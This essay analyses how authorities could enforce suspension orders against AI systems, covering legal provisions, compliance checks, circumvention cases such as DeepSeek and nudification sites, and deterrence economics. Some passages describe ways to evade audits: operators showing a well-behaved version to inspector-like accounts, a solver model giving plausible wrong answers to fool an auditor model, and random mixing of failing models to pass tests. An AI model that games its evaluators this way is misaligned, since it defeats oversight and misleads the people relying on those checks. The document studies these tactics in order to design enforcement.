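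European law allows an order to cover more than the system inspectors tested. Under Article 79, a company must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. Authorities can also demand information about other products with the same technical characteristics, which would help them find the other copies.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspension order would also cover modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned and compressed ones, and later models that anyone bound by the order trains largely on the suspended model's outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. This would stop a developer from making a small change and releasing the model under a new name. It would also cover versions in which the change had removed the hazard, and the developer would have to apply for an exemption for each one. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly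 help them, so it would not apply to someone independently running a copy downloaded earlier.

### Appeals and return to service

An operator needs a quick way to get a mistaken order lifted. Under the 2019 regulation, an authority must state its exact grounds and tell the operator how to appeal and by when. The time limits vary between countries. In cases that the AI Office handles, the operator may also offer binding commitments to fix the problem, and the Office can close the case on that condition. It can reopen the case if the operator breaks its commitments or has supplied misleading information.

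Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but could skip this step if the danger were too imminent. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, so if both used all their time, the Secretary would have only five days left to replace it with a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary would have to justify the order with evidence at the hearing but would also decide the outcome. A court could review only a final order, and the suspension would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

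An expiry date on a suspension makes sense when the government acts on preliminary evidence, because it prevents a weak case from keeping a model off the market indefinitely. It makes less sense after a system has failed a random audit twice, because a faulty system would return to the market if officials missed a deadline. The authority should instead keep the suspension in place until the system passes a new test, and offer that test quickly so that sound systems do not have to wait.

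The order should state the conditions for restoring the system, as the FRONTIER Act would require. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company withdraws a model after attackers learn to get past its filters. It trains its defences against the new attacks, tests the model, possibly has outsiders certify the results, and then restores the service.

The test for returning a suspended system to service should be harder to pass by luck than the test that first flagged it. An unrepaired hazardous system has a 20% chance of passing the 100-task test, and a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. With the 300-task test, those chances fall to about 1% and 3%, while a sound system still passes 96% of the time. The tasks should be new each time, because an operator who knows the old ones can fix only those answers.

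A system that has passed can still fall out of compliance again when its operator updates it. The authority can therefore inspect every returning system again in the following quarter instead of relying on the random draw. Even if all 75 suspended systems came back at once, these inspections would use about 4% of the quarter's 1,800 audits.

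## Checking that suspended systems stay off

In the running example, operators obey 70% of suspension orders, which leaves about 22 flagged hazardous systems running each quarter. A real authority would have to measure the compliance rate by going back to each system more than once, because operators can fail to comply in several ways.

An operator can refuse to suspend a system, or stop it weeks after the deadline. It can withdraw only part of the service, for example by closing the website but leaving the programming interface open to business customers. It can also stop the system while inspectors are watching and quietly restart it later, or close the service and reopen it under another name.

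| What the operator does | How the authority can notice | What the authority may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Tries to use the system as an ordinary customer after the deadline | An operator that blocks the authority's own internet addresses |
| Delays | Repeats the attempt daily and records when the system stops | Nothing, but the harm continues in the meantime |
| Withdraws part of the service | Tries the website, the app, copies already installed and the programming interface | Access under private contracts |
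| Resumes quietly | Checks at random times for months afterwards | A service that reopens only to known customers |
| Returns under another name | Looks for new services with the same owner, design or payment account, and gives them the tasks the old one failed | A service with a new owner and a new model |

If an inspector only visited the website once, just after the deadline, the last three operators in the table could all pass as obedient.

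### Recognising a renamed service

An operator can easily reopen a suspended system under another name, and the new service starts with a clean record. If the operator doesn't register the new service, the system also drops off the register.

Websites that make fake nude images from ordinary photos give some idea of how inspectors could trace links between AI services. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) describes how page designs recurred across the Clothoff, Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes sites. Three companies at first seemed to own different sites, with Itai Tech named only on Undress and Nudify, but older copies of at least three Clothoff sites saved by Google also named Itai Tech. According to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*, the British regulator Ofcom later fined Itai Tech £50,000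 because Undress.cc lacked effective age checks. This doesn't prove that one site replaced another after an order, but an inspector who had suspended Undress.cc would have had good reason to look at the others.

Owners' names are useful only if somebody checks them. American Sunlight Project's *Meta's Unsuccessful Crackdown* reports that advertisers of nudifying apps could enter "AB" or "111" as their business name in Meta's advertising system. Testing a new service on the tasks given to the suspended one is harder to evade, but it can produce false matches, since two unrelated services built on the same open-weight model may fail in the same way. A shared payment account would be stronger evidence of a link.

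A closed service can return quickly, as operators of Telegram groups have shown. The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives* summarises research by AI Forensics on Italian and Spanish groups that share intimate images without consent, where nudifying bots are among the most sought-after services. Closed groups reopened within hours under the same name. Sky TG24's *Chiusi per abusi e violenze, i gruppi Telegram riaprono in due giorni* (2026) describes a later case in which Italian groups were back within days. A chat group is easier to rebuild than most AI services, but a check in the next quarter would come far too late for any service that returned this quickly.

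### South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek

In February 2025, South Korea's data protection commission found that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had collected too much personal information and sent user data to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The commission recommended a suspension, and DeepSeek agreed. Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reports that the Apple and Google app stores stopped offering the app in South Korea at 6 p.m. on 15 February.

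People who had already installed the app could still use it, and so could anyone on a PC. A commission official said the company had no suitable way to cut off existing users and that blocking the service "is not easy". The commission didn't yet know how many people had downloaded the app, so it couldn't say how much use had stopped. It advised existing users not to type personal information into the app.

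DeepSeek had complied with the commission's suspension, which covered only new downloads. Existing users could still send their data to the company, yet an authority that counted obeyed orders would record full compliance. An order should therefore state which uses must stop, and the authority should count a system as stopped only when those uses have ended.

Downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they stopped. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, DeepSeek had accepted only some of the commission's recommendations. It had added a Korean privacy policy and a way for users to refuse certain uses of their data. The commission had also told it to delete the prompts it had sent to a ByteDance subsidiary, but an official said the commission had not yet verified that it had done so. Checking the deletion before downloads resumed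 would have given DeepSeek a stronger reason to supply the evidence quickly.

### The first day of Europe's nudification ban

The EU's ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026. That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable in the EU, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament and reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only site that appeared to be down was under Estonian law.

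The researchers, from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the news outlet Indicator, had tested the sites with a realistic AI-generated photo. *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from Austria's Green party, says that none of the sites refused the photo, eight began to "undress" it without payment, and five delivered a nude image for free. Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box to tick.

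Nine out of ten operators were disobeying a general ban, not suspension orders. The researchers checked on the law's first day, before authorities had had time to investigate and order individual sites to close. A week earlier, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no authority responsible for the ban, according to Die Grünen's *Schilling/van Sparrentak/Grüne* (2026). The result suggests that few of these operators will stop until somebody makes them, and an authority could use it as a baseline when it starts sending orders.

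### Users who get around a block

Even when a service closes completely in one country, some of its users may still reach it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, had responded. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Italy's index of Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, was 52 points higher than the comparison predicted. The gap faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymous browsing network, was about 9% higher over the week, though use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

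*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, found that VPN searches returned to their earlier level once it ended. These figures show that people looked for ways around the block, but not what share of Italian ChatGPT users succeeded. An authority would need the operator's records or a survey to estimate that share.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also measured how the ban affected software developers. Their first version, based on about 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, found that Italian developers who belonged to an organisation were about 50% less likely to release software on the first two working days, and then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that estimate with an analysis of more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, which compared four working days before the ban with four after it.

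The new analysis found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced developers closed slightly fewer reported problems. Other AI coding tools stayed available, and some developers probably got around the block, so the result is weak evidence of how much a lasting suspension would disrupt work. It does suggest that a short one can cause little disruption when users have other tools, although some may turn to untested systems.

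### What car recalls suggest about obedience

Nobody seems to have published a compliance rate for orders against AI systems. Car recalls may be the closest comparison with good records, since the manufacturer offers a free repair but each owner has to bring the car in. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, told Congress that by the fifth quarter of a recall, owners had obtained repairs for 60% of the vehicles that major manufacturers recalled between 2014 and 2018. Completion typically stalls eventually at between 75% and 87%, according to an industry analysis of ten years of data described by Digital Dealer.

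If every owner had the same chance of acting each quarter, a 60% repair rate after five quarters would mean a chance of about 17% a quarter, and 97% of the cars would be repaired after five years. Repairs instead stall at 75% to 87%, which suggests that some owners never act. However, the 60% and the 75% to 87% come from different sets of recalls, and some of the unrepaired cars may have been scrapped.

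Manufacturers can repair some recalled cars remotely, and GAO, the US government's audit office, says such recalls are becoming more common. A hosted AI service is similar, because one operator can switch it off for everyone. Copies on separate devices are more like older cars, because somebody has to act on each one. But a car owner usually gains from a free repair, whereas an operator usually loses money by obeying a suspension, so an AI authority shouldn't assume that operators will obey its orders more often than car owners complete recall repairs.

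### Whether the same operators keep disobeying

For an authority that intends to run for years, it matters whether non-compliance is random or persistent. Suppose that each order has a fresh 70% chance of being obeyed, so an operator that ignored one order might well obey the next. Inspectors flag a given listed hazardous system with probability 0.16 a quarter, so the system stops with probability 0.16 × 0.7 = 0.112. Since the list covers 90% of hazardous systems:

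share stopped after m quarters = 0.9 × (1 − 0.888^m)

Now suppose instead that 70% of operators always obey and 30% never do. The programme can only ever stop the systems of the 70%:

share stopped after m quarters = 0.9 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.84^m)

| Quarters | Every order has a 70% chance | 30% of operators never obey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 32% |
| 8 | 55% | 47% |
| 20 | 82% | 61% |
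| Very many | approaches 90% | approaches 63% |

After a year the difference is only 12 of the 500 hazardous systems (about 170 against 158), which the authority would hardly notice in its totals. In the long run it grows to 135 systems. Neither column includes new hazardous systems, which would lower the share that the programme can stop.

The authority can learn much sooner how much non-compliance is persistent by immediately sending a second order to the 22 operators that ignored the first. If non-compliance is random, about 15 will obey. If it is persistent, none will. If half of it is persistent, about 9 will, because 11 will never obey and the other 11 each have an 82% chance of obeying. With only 22 cases a quarter, the authority should combine several quarters of data before it trusts the result.

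Sending a second order promptly could itself stop more hazardous systems. The 34% in the table is for a programme in which an operator that ignores an order gets another only when the lottery picks its system again and the test flags it, which takes about 19 months on average. If the authority instead sent a second order at once, and each order independently had a 70% chance of being obeyed, 91% of the operators ordered to stop would comply, and the programme would stop about 42% of hazardous systems in the first year. Achieving the same result by inspecting more systems would take about 540 extra audits a quarter. If the same 30% of operators ignore every order, a second order achieves nothing, and the authority needs another way to stop their systems.

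### Checking suspended systems again

Secret restarts of suspended systems can undo much of the programme's work. Suppose that non-compliance is random, but 10% of the stopped systems start again each quarter and the authority relies on the lottery to find them. After a year, about 149 hazardous systems would be off instead of 170. In the long run, restarts would offset new suspensions, and the number would level off at about 250, far below the 450 on the list.

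The authority should therefore keep suspended systems on a separate watch list and check all of them. It can check a hosted service at almost no cost by having a computer try to log in from an ordinary home connection. If it does this once a week, on a random day, it would notice a restarted service in less than two weeks. These checks only need to show whether the system is running, so they don't require another 100-task test.

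An outsider can't log in to a system that a company runs internally, or to a private copy of an open-weight model. Inspectors would have to visit the operator or examine its logs and computing bills, and an operator that has moved the system to another machine may show them only the old machine. Since visits are expensive, the authority could concentrate them on the operators most likely to disobey. NHTSA does something similar for cars, using a statistical model to identify high-risk recalls whose repair rates are falling behind (NHTSA, 2025). An AI authority would need a few years of its own records before it could build such a model.

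### Acting through app stores, hosts and payment firms

When an operator keeps refusing, the authority can raise the penalty or turn to the companies the operator depends on. Relatively few companies serve many of the nudification sites. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* found that, of 85 sites sampled, 62 appeared to get hosting or content delivery from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 53 let visitors log in with a Google account. All ten sites tested for the European ban used Cloudflare, and at least five took payments through companies such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal.

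If 30% of operators never obey and these companies could shut off half of those operators' systems, the programme would stop about 380 of the 500 hazardous systems in the long run instead of 315. In the first year it would stop about 192 instead of 158. The true share could be much lower than half, because each kind of company controls only some of the ways people reach or pay for a system.

App stores can remove an app within hours, but they don't control websites. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps in the Apple and Google stores specifically aimed at making nude images, but a Google search immediately led to lists of websites for making them. Stores also miss some apps. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reported that San Francisco sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 nudify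 apps in July 2026. The face-swapping apps described earlier offered the same function under a more innocent label. On the first day of the EU ban, the European Commission asked both stores, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping such tools from spreading, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026). It made the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

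A hosting company can take a whole service offline, but the operator can move to another host, perhaps in a country whose authorities won't help. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 nudification websites, of which 163 appeared to be accessible from the United Kingdom. The most visited site drew 9 million of the more than 40 million monthly visitors, so an authority with limited staff should start with the largest sites.

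An authority can also order internet providers to block a site, but the listed addresses go out of date and sometimes belong to someone else. TorrentFreak's *Homebrew transparency portal reveals needlessly blocked pirate sites* (2024) reports that only nine of the 98 web addresses in a French order against a pirate library were still active. In Italy, providers had to block many innocent websites because they shared Cloudflare addresses with the targets. A block that cuts off a hundred lawful sites may do more harm than the system it stops, so the authority should ask for the removal of a named account or domain where it can.

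Payment firms can cut off a service's income without affecting anyone else's website. That should work well against an operator that charges for everything, but five of the ten tested sites produced a nude image for free, and sellers in the Telegram groups also took cryptocurrency. Losing card payments would probably shrink these businesses over months, which is too slow for an urgent suspension.

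None of these companies can do much about a model that anyone can download. In 2026, AI Forensics audited small hosted applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and found that only 3% moderated their own output, according to The Next Web. Banning one app doesn't stop developers from building another on the same model. Hugging Face could also remove the model, which would make new copies harder to get, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it, just as South Koreans who had already installed DeepSeek could.

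## Setting penalties that make compliance pay

An operator decides how safe to make its system long before an inspector tests it, and the unsafe version is often more profitable. It may save the cost of filters and testing, or attract customers whom a safer version would turn away. To deter the operator from choosing it, the authority has to make the expected loss from a flag larger than that gain.

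### How large the loss has to be

Economists usually start from a 1968 model by Gary Becker, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the expected penalty. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on pollution rules, gives the version for random inspections. A firm complies if complying costs no more than the chance of inspection times the fine. With a test that misses some hazardous systems, the condition becomes:

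c × s × F ≥ b

An operator gains b each quarter by running a hazardous system instead of a sound one, and loses F in total if inspectors flag the system, including income lost during a suspension. In the running example, the chance of a flag is 16% a quarter, so F must be at least 6.25b. That equals the operator's average gain before a flag, since the system runs for 6.25 quarters on average before inspectors flag it.

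False alarms raise the required penalty slightly. A sound system has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged each quarter, so complying cuts the risk from 16% to 1% instead of to zero, and F has to be about 6.7 times the gain. The longer second test lowers this to about 6.4 times. For an operator that can stay off the list, c is zero, so no penalty is large enough.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that companies that ignore the Act's transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of general-purpose models face the same maximum. If the chance of a flag is 16% each quarter, a €15 million fine would deter gains of up to €2.4 million a quarter. For companies with turnover above €500 million, the 3% limit applies and would deter gains of up to about 1.9% of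 turnover a year. A large provider that could gain 5% of turnover a year by skipping a safeguard would profit more by risking the fine. But there are few such providers, so the AI Office could examine each of them every quarter. The same fine would then deter gains of up to 9.6% of turnover a year.

Those are maximum fines, and actual fines can be far smaller. Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000, which at the same 16% would deter only operators gaining less than £8,000 a quarter.

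A suspension adds to the fine, but how much it adds depends on the operator's lawful business. The table shows three invented services and a suspension that lasts one quarter:

| Service | Quarterly profit if run safely | Extra profit if run unsafely | Loss from the suspension | Total loss needed to deter | Fine needed as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital assistant that skips some testing | €1,000,000 | €50,000 | €1,050,000 | €312,500 | None |
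| Chatbot that skips age checks | €1,000,000 | €500,000 | €1,500,000 | €3,125,000 | €1,625,000 |
| Nudification site | €0 | €500,000 | €500,000 | €3,125,000 | €2,625,000 |

The hospital assistant's operator would lose so much from a suspension that the authority needs no fine. The nudification site has no lawful income to protect, so a suspension takes away only the profits that its operator would have given up by complying. An operator that intends to ignore the order does not lose those profits.

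Fines also stop working when the operator can't pay. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that no fine can exceed the offender's wealth, so fines may not be enough to deter people with little money. According to research that Heyes cites, some American corporations have exploited this by putting their most environmentally risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets. An AI company could do the same with a risky app unless the law let the authority collect from the parent company.

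The penalty should also grow with the seriousness of the fault, a principle known as marginal deterrence. If the penalty is €1 million for every hazardous system, it gives an operator that has already dropped one safeguard no reason to keep the others. Heyes notes that neglecting this principle explains some cases in which higher penalties made compliance worse.

### When the authority also responds to incentives

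The deterrence condition assumes a fixed inspection rate, but an authority that finds few violations may assign its inspectors to other work. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which the authority chooses whether to inspect at the same time as the operator chooses whether to comply.

Suppose an inspection costs the authority €4,000, and catching a hazardous system is worth €100,000 to it in prevented harm. The operator gains €50,000 a quarter from running a hazardous system and loses €312,500 if inspectors flag it. Since the test catches 80% of hazardous systems, the average results for one system in one quarter are:

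| | Authority inspects | Authority does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator runs a hazardous system** | Operator −€200,000; authority +€76,000 | Operator +€50,000; authority 0 |
| **Operator runs a sound system** | Operator 0; authority −€4,000 | Operator 0; authority 0 |

The authority's figures leave out the harm a hazardous system does with or without an inspection, because that harm doesn't affect whether inspecting is worthwhile.

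If the authority never inspected, every operator would run a hazardous system, and inspections would become worthwhile. If it inspected everyone, no operator would, and inspections would be a waste of money. The only stable outcome is one in which both sides mix their choices, at rates that leave neither side anything to gain by changing. Writing I for the cost of an inspection and V for the value of a catch:

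- The operator is indifferent when b = c × s × F, so the inspection rate is c = b / (sF) = 50,000 / 250,000 = 20%.
- The authority is indifferent when I = q × s × V, so the violation rate is q = I / (sV) = 4,000 / 80,000 = 5%.

With these numbers, the game gives the running example's 20% coverage and 5% hazard rate. If lawmakers double the penalty to €625,000, the inspection rate falls to 10% but the violation rate stays at 5%, because F does not appear in the formula for q. Tsebelis (1990) drew this general conclusion, known as the paradox of penalties, from a game between criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. As Spengler explains, Tsebelis showed that Becker's result, that larger penalties reduce crime, does not hold once the police also respond.

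In this game, violations would fall if inspections were cheaper, the test were better or the authority valued catches more. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the violation rate, from 5% to 2.5%. Costly wrong flags raise the violation rate because they make inspecting less attractive to the authority. If 5% of sound systems fail the test and each wrong flag costs the authority €20,000 in appeals, the rate rises to about 6.2%.

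The paradox depends on the authority valuing a catch the same whatever the size of the fine. If it kept the fines as income, a catch would be worth €412,500, and the violation rate would fall to 1.2%. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game with payoffs drawn from empirical studies and found that harsher punishment may affect offending. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* uses a different model, in which harsher punishment narrows the range of monitoring levels the authority can put into practice, so deterrence can fall.

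The paradox also requires that the authority be free to cut inspections. In the running example, the budget fixes coverage at 20%, so doubling the penalty would deter more operators. The problem could return a few years later if lawmakers see that inspectors find few violations and cut the budget.

### Announcing the inspection rate

An authority can avoid the paradox by announcing its inspection rate in advance and sticking to it. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) credits this idea, called inspector leadership, to a 1966 paper by Michael Maschler. The authority inspects at random, at the rate that leaves the other side indifferent between complying and violating, and the other side then complies instead of randomizing between the two.

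The authority in the example could announce an inspection rate of 21% to give operators a strict preference for complying. A hazardous system would then cost its operator €52,500 a quarter on average, slightly more than the €50,000 it gains, so a calculating operator would comply. Inspections would cost the authority €840 per system. Without the commitment, 5% of systems would be hazardous, and if each did €100,000 of harm, the harm would average €5,000 per system. Over the 9,000 listed systems, the authority would spend about €7.6 million a quarter on inspections to avoid about €45 million of harm.

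The promise is hard to keep because, once every operator complies, that €7.6 million pays for inspections that find almost nothing but false alarms, and a new minister may well want to spend it elsewhere. The promise is more credible if the law sets a minimum number of audits, the budget runs for several years, and the authority publishes how many inspections it has completed.

The scheme can still work if audits sometimes raise false alarms. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) find that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected side still obeys the rules when the inspector announces a procedure that can produce false alarms.

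Operators can also count visits. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period. With one inspection for four quarters and a penalty equal to the operator's gain from a violation, the inspector should visit with probability 1/5 in the first quarter. If the inspection remains unused, the probability rises to 1/4, then 1/3, then 1 in the last quarter. Once the visit has taken place, the operator can break the rules freely for the rest of the year, even if the inspector committed to an announced strategy at the start. A yearly quota for each operator therefore has the same weakness as rotation, and separate quarterly draws avoid it.

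### Inspecting past offenders more often

Even if the authority can't afford more inspections or impose larger fines, it could get more compliance by treating operators according to their record, as the economist Winston Harrington showed in 1988. He wanted to explain why American firms seemed to obey pollution rules that the government barely enforced. Heyes cites Connecticut, where officials knew of about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases, for an average of $221. Official figures may have overstated compliance, since the US government's audit office estimated in 1979 that only 3% of the sources classed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

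In Harrington's model, inspectors divide firms into an ordinary group and a watched group. They rarely visit the ordinary group, and a firm they catch breaking the rules there pays little or nothing but moves to the watched group. Inspectors visit the watched group more often and fine violators heavily, and a firm that passes an inspection there has a chance of returning to the ordinary group.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on students. In one version, complying cost 200 a period. Firms in the watched group faced a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300, so breaking the rule cost 150 on average, and a firm that looked only one period ahead would break it. But a firm that complied had a 45% chance each period of returning to the ordinary group, where inspections were rarer and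 the fine was only 50. With future costs discounted by 10% a period, complying until release costs about 877 in the long run, against 1,500 for always breaking the rule. When the chance of release after a clean inspection fell from 90% to 10%, complying cost about 1,737, so breaking the rule was cheaper.

In the version with the 90% chance of release, the theory predicts that nobody in the ordinary group complies and everybody in the watched group does. Among 114 students, the actual rates were 11% and 63%. The students responded to the incentives in the predicted direction, but much less sharply than predicted. Cason and Gangadharan could explain the results by assuming that people are more likely, but not certain, to choose the more profitable option.

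Harrington's scheme could help an AI authority whose penalties are too small. Suppose the most it can make an operator lose is four times the quarterly gain from breaking the rules. With 20% coverage, the expected penalty is 0.64 of the gain, so every operator that weighs the two breaks the rules. Now suppose the authority forgives a first failure and moves the operator to a watched group, where another failure brings the full penalty. With the same 1,800 audits, it could inspect 17% of the ordinary group and 25% of the watched group each quarter. Operators in the watched group would comply to return to the ordinary group, and at any time about 36% of all operators would be complying instead of none.

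That calculation assumes that all operators gain the same amount from breaking the rules. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumption that firms are identical and their costs are known. If half the AI operators gained only half as much, those operators would all comply under uniform inspections, and overall compliance would be 50%. Under the two-group scheme, those operators too would take advantage of the free first failure, and compliance would fall to 36%. It is probably safer to keep the full penalty for everyone and use an operator's record only to set its inspection frequency.

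Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, also found that the two groups don't help if the authority wants everyone to comply all the time, because a firm that always complies loses nothing by being in the watched group. The penalty in the ordinary group then has to deter violations by itself, just as with uniform inspections. This probably rules out Harrington's scheme for the most dangerous AI systems.

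Friesen also proposed a scheme that needs fewer audits, for regulators with more modest goals. Firms move into the watched group at random, inspectors visit only that group, and firms leave it by passing an inspection. But an AI authority that used this scheme would have no data on how many systems in the ordinary group are hazardous.

Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, offer a different explanation for lenient enforcement. Suppose a firm has two plants, complying costs 15 at each, and the largest possible fine is 10 at each. The firm will break the rules at both plants even if inspectors always catch it. But if the agency offers to overlook one plant in return for compliance at the other, the firm will accept, since 15 is less than the 20 it would otherwise pay in fines. An AI authority could make the same bargain with a company that runs two hazardous systems, but it would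 have to knowingly leave one of them running, which would be hard to defend if that system hurt someone.

### Owning up or hiding

An authority can encourage operators to report faults they discover in their own systems by charging a lower fine to those that do. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how low the fine should be. In the example, an operator that stays silent for a quarter has a 16% chance of losing €312,500, or €50,000 on average. If the authority lowers the fine to €50,000 or slightly less for operators that report, operators have no reason to stay silent. Breaking the rules still costs as much on average, so deterrence is unchanged, and inspectors can skip the operators that have reported.

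That would save at most about 90 of the 1,800 audits a quarter, since only 5% of listed systems are hazardous. The information would be worth more, because the authority would immediately learn about hazardous systems that it otherwise takes 19 months on average to find.

The scheme is less attractive to an operator that can repair the fault quietly. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford 2008) adds self-reporting to Harrington's model and assumes that inspectors can't detect a violation once a firm has corrected it. In that model, firms in the ordinary group never report a violation if they would have to pay any fine for it. AI operators can often patch a fault in an afternoon, so they may have little reason to report it. A quiet patch fixes one system but leaves the same fault in other operators' copies of the model, so the authority should consider waiving the whole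 fine for faults that others may share.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does something close to this. Stafford describes a policy under which a firm can avoid the punitive part of the penalty if it reports a violation within 21 days of finding it and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The firm still has to pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule, so it can't profit from a deliberate violation that it later reports. The policy excludes repeat violations and ones that caused serious harm. In 2005, about 1,500 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities the EPA regulated reported violations.

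Firms can also use reports to their advantage. An earlier study cited by Stafford found that most violations reported in the policy's first years concerned paperwork, and suggested that some firms might report minor faults to draw attention away from serious ones. In Stafford's model, if reporting helps a firm leave the watched group, some firms report faults instead of obeying the rules. An AI authority can prevent this by lowering the fine for a reported fault without lowering the operator's chance of inspection.

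Large penalties can make hiding worthwhile. Heyes describes firms that invest in "uninspectability", for example by building clean but useless parts of a plant for inspectors to sample. An AI operator could run a well-behaved version for accounts that look like inspectors'. Suppose this costs €20,000 a quarter and cuts the test's sensitivity from 80% to 20%. The operator still gains €50,000 a quarter from its hazardous system, and its average quarterly costs are:

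| Penalty if flagged | Breaking the rules openly | Breaking the rules and hiding it | Best choice for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| €150,000 | €24,000 | €26,000 | Break them openly |
| €312,500 | €50,000 | €32,500 | Hide |
| €600,000 | €96,000 | €44,000 | Hide |
| €800,000 | €128,000 | €52,000 | Comply |

Raising the penalty from €150,000 to €600,000 leads the operator to hide the violation rather than stop it. The chance of a flag falls from 16% to 4% a quarter, so the audits find fewer hazardous systems. To deter an operator that can hide violations this cheaply, the penalty has to be 15 times the quarterly gain instead of 6.25 times.

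Heyes recommends more thorough but less frequent inspections than the standard theory suggests, because thorough inspections make hiding faults less worthwhile. If a deeper audit caught hidden faults half the time, the operator in the table would comply at a penalty of €312,500. But if deeper audits took twice as long and coverage fell to 10%, the operator would go back to breaking the rules openly. The advice therefore helps only if the authority can find hidden faults without losing much coverage.

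Making compliance cheaper avoids this problem. In a model of illegal waste dumping that Heyes describes, a higher fine could lead firms to dump more because they would spend more on contesting their cases. Cheaper legal disposal, however, always reduced dumping. The equivalent for AI would be free test suites and ready-made safeguards, which reduce what developers gain by skipping tests or safeguards.

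### Models made for AI

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to AI in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, where they train one language model to solve programming problems and another to audit the answers. The solver gains from a plausible wrong answer but loses reward if the auditor catches it, while the auditor is penalised for each audit and false alarm. The equilibrium has the same form as in the inspection game, so a harsher penalty for the solver reduces auditing without improving the solver's behaviour.

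Agarwal and colleagues respond by adjusting the rewards for both models during training. With a small model, this cut fabricated answers on a programming benchmark by up to 52%. An authority can't adjust its penalties that quickly because most are set by law, and companies don't learn by gradient updates. Still, the result suggests that whoever sets penalties should also watch how the penalties affect inspectors' incentives.

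Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask whether a regulator that sees only a system's outputs can get non-compliant providers to stay out of the market by choice. The provider pays an entry fee and gets a licence that limits its earnings based on test results. Suppose the fee is €100,000, and the licence allows €200,000 in earnings after a pass and nothing after a failure. A sound system passes the running example's test 95% of the time, so it earns €190,000 on average. A hazardous one passes 20% of the time and earns €40,000 on average, which is less than the fee, so its provider has no reason to enter.

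A scheme of this kind can separate compliant from non-compliant providers perfectly only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails. (The set of failing results must also be closed, a technical condition.) Many rules let some of these mixtures pass. Suppose a medical chatbot must be right at least 80% of the time for both men and women. One model is right 95% of the time for men and 70% for women, and another is the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each user to one of them at random gets 82.5% for both groups and passes without improving either model. This result assumes that providers are rational and know how their own systems perform, and the scheme does not physically stop a provider that enters anyway.

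*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) models a game in which users decide whether to adopt an AI product, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. In one set of payoffs, safety costs a developer 0.5 and the penalty for an unsafe product is 1.5, so a developer does better by complying if the chance of enforcement is above one third. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5 or 5, and the regulator earns a reward for each unsafe developer it catches. When enforcement costs 5, the regulator does better by enforcing only if the reward is above 5.5, even if every developer is unsafe.

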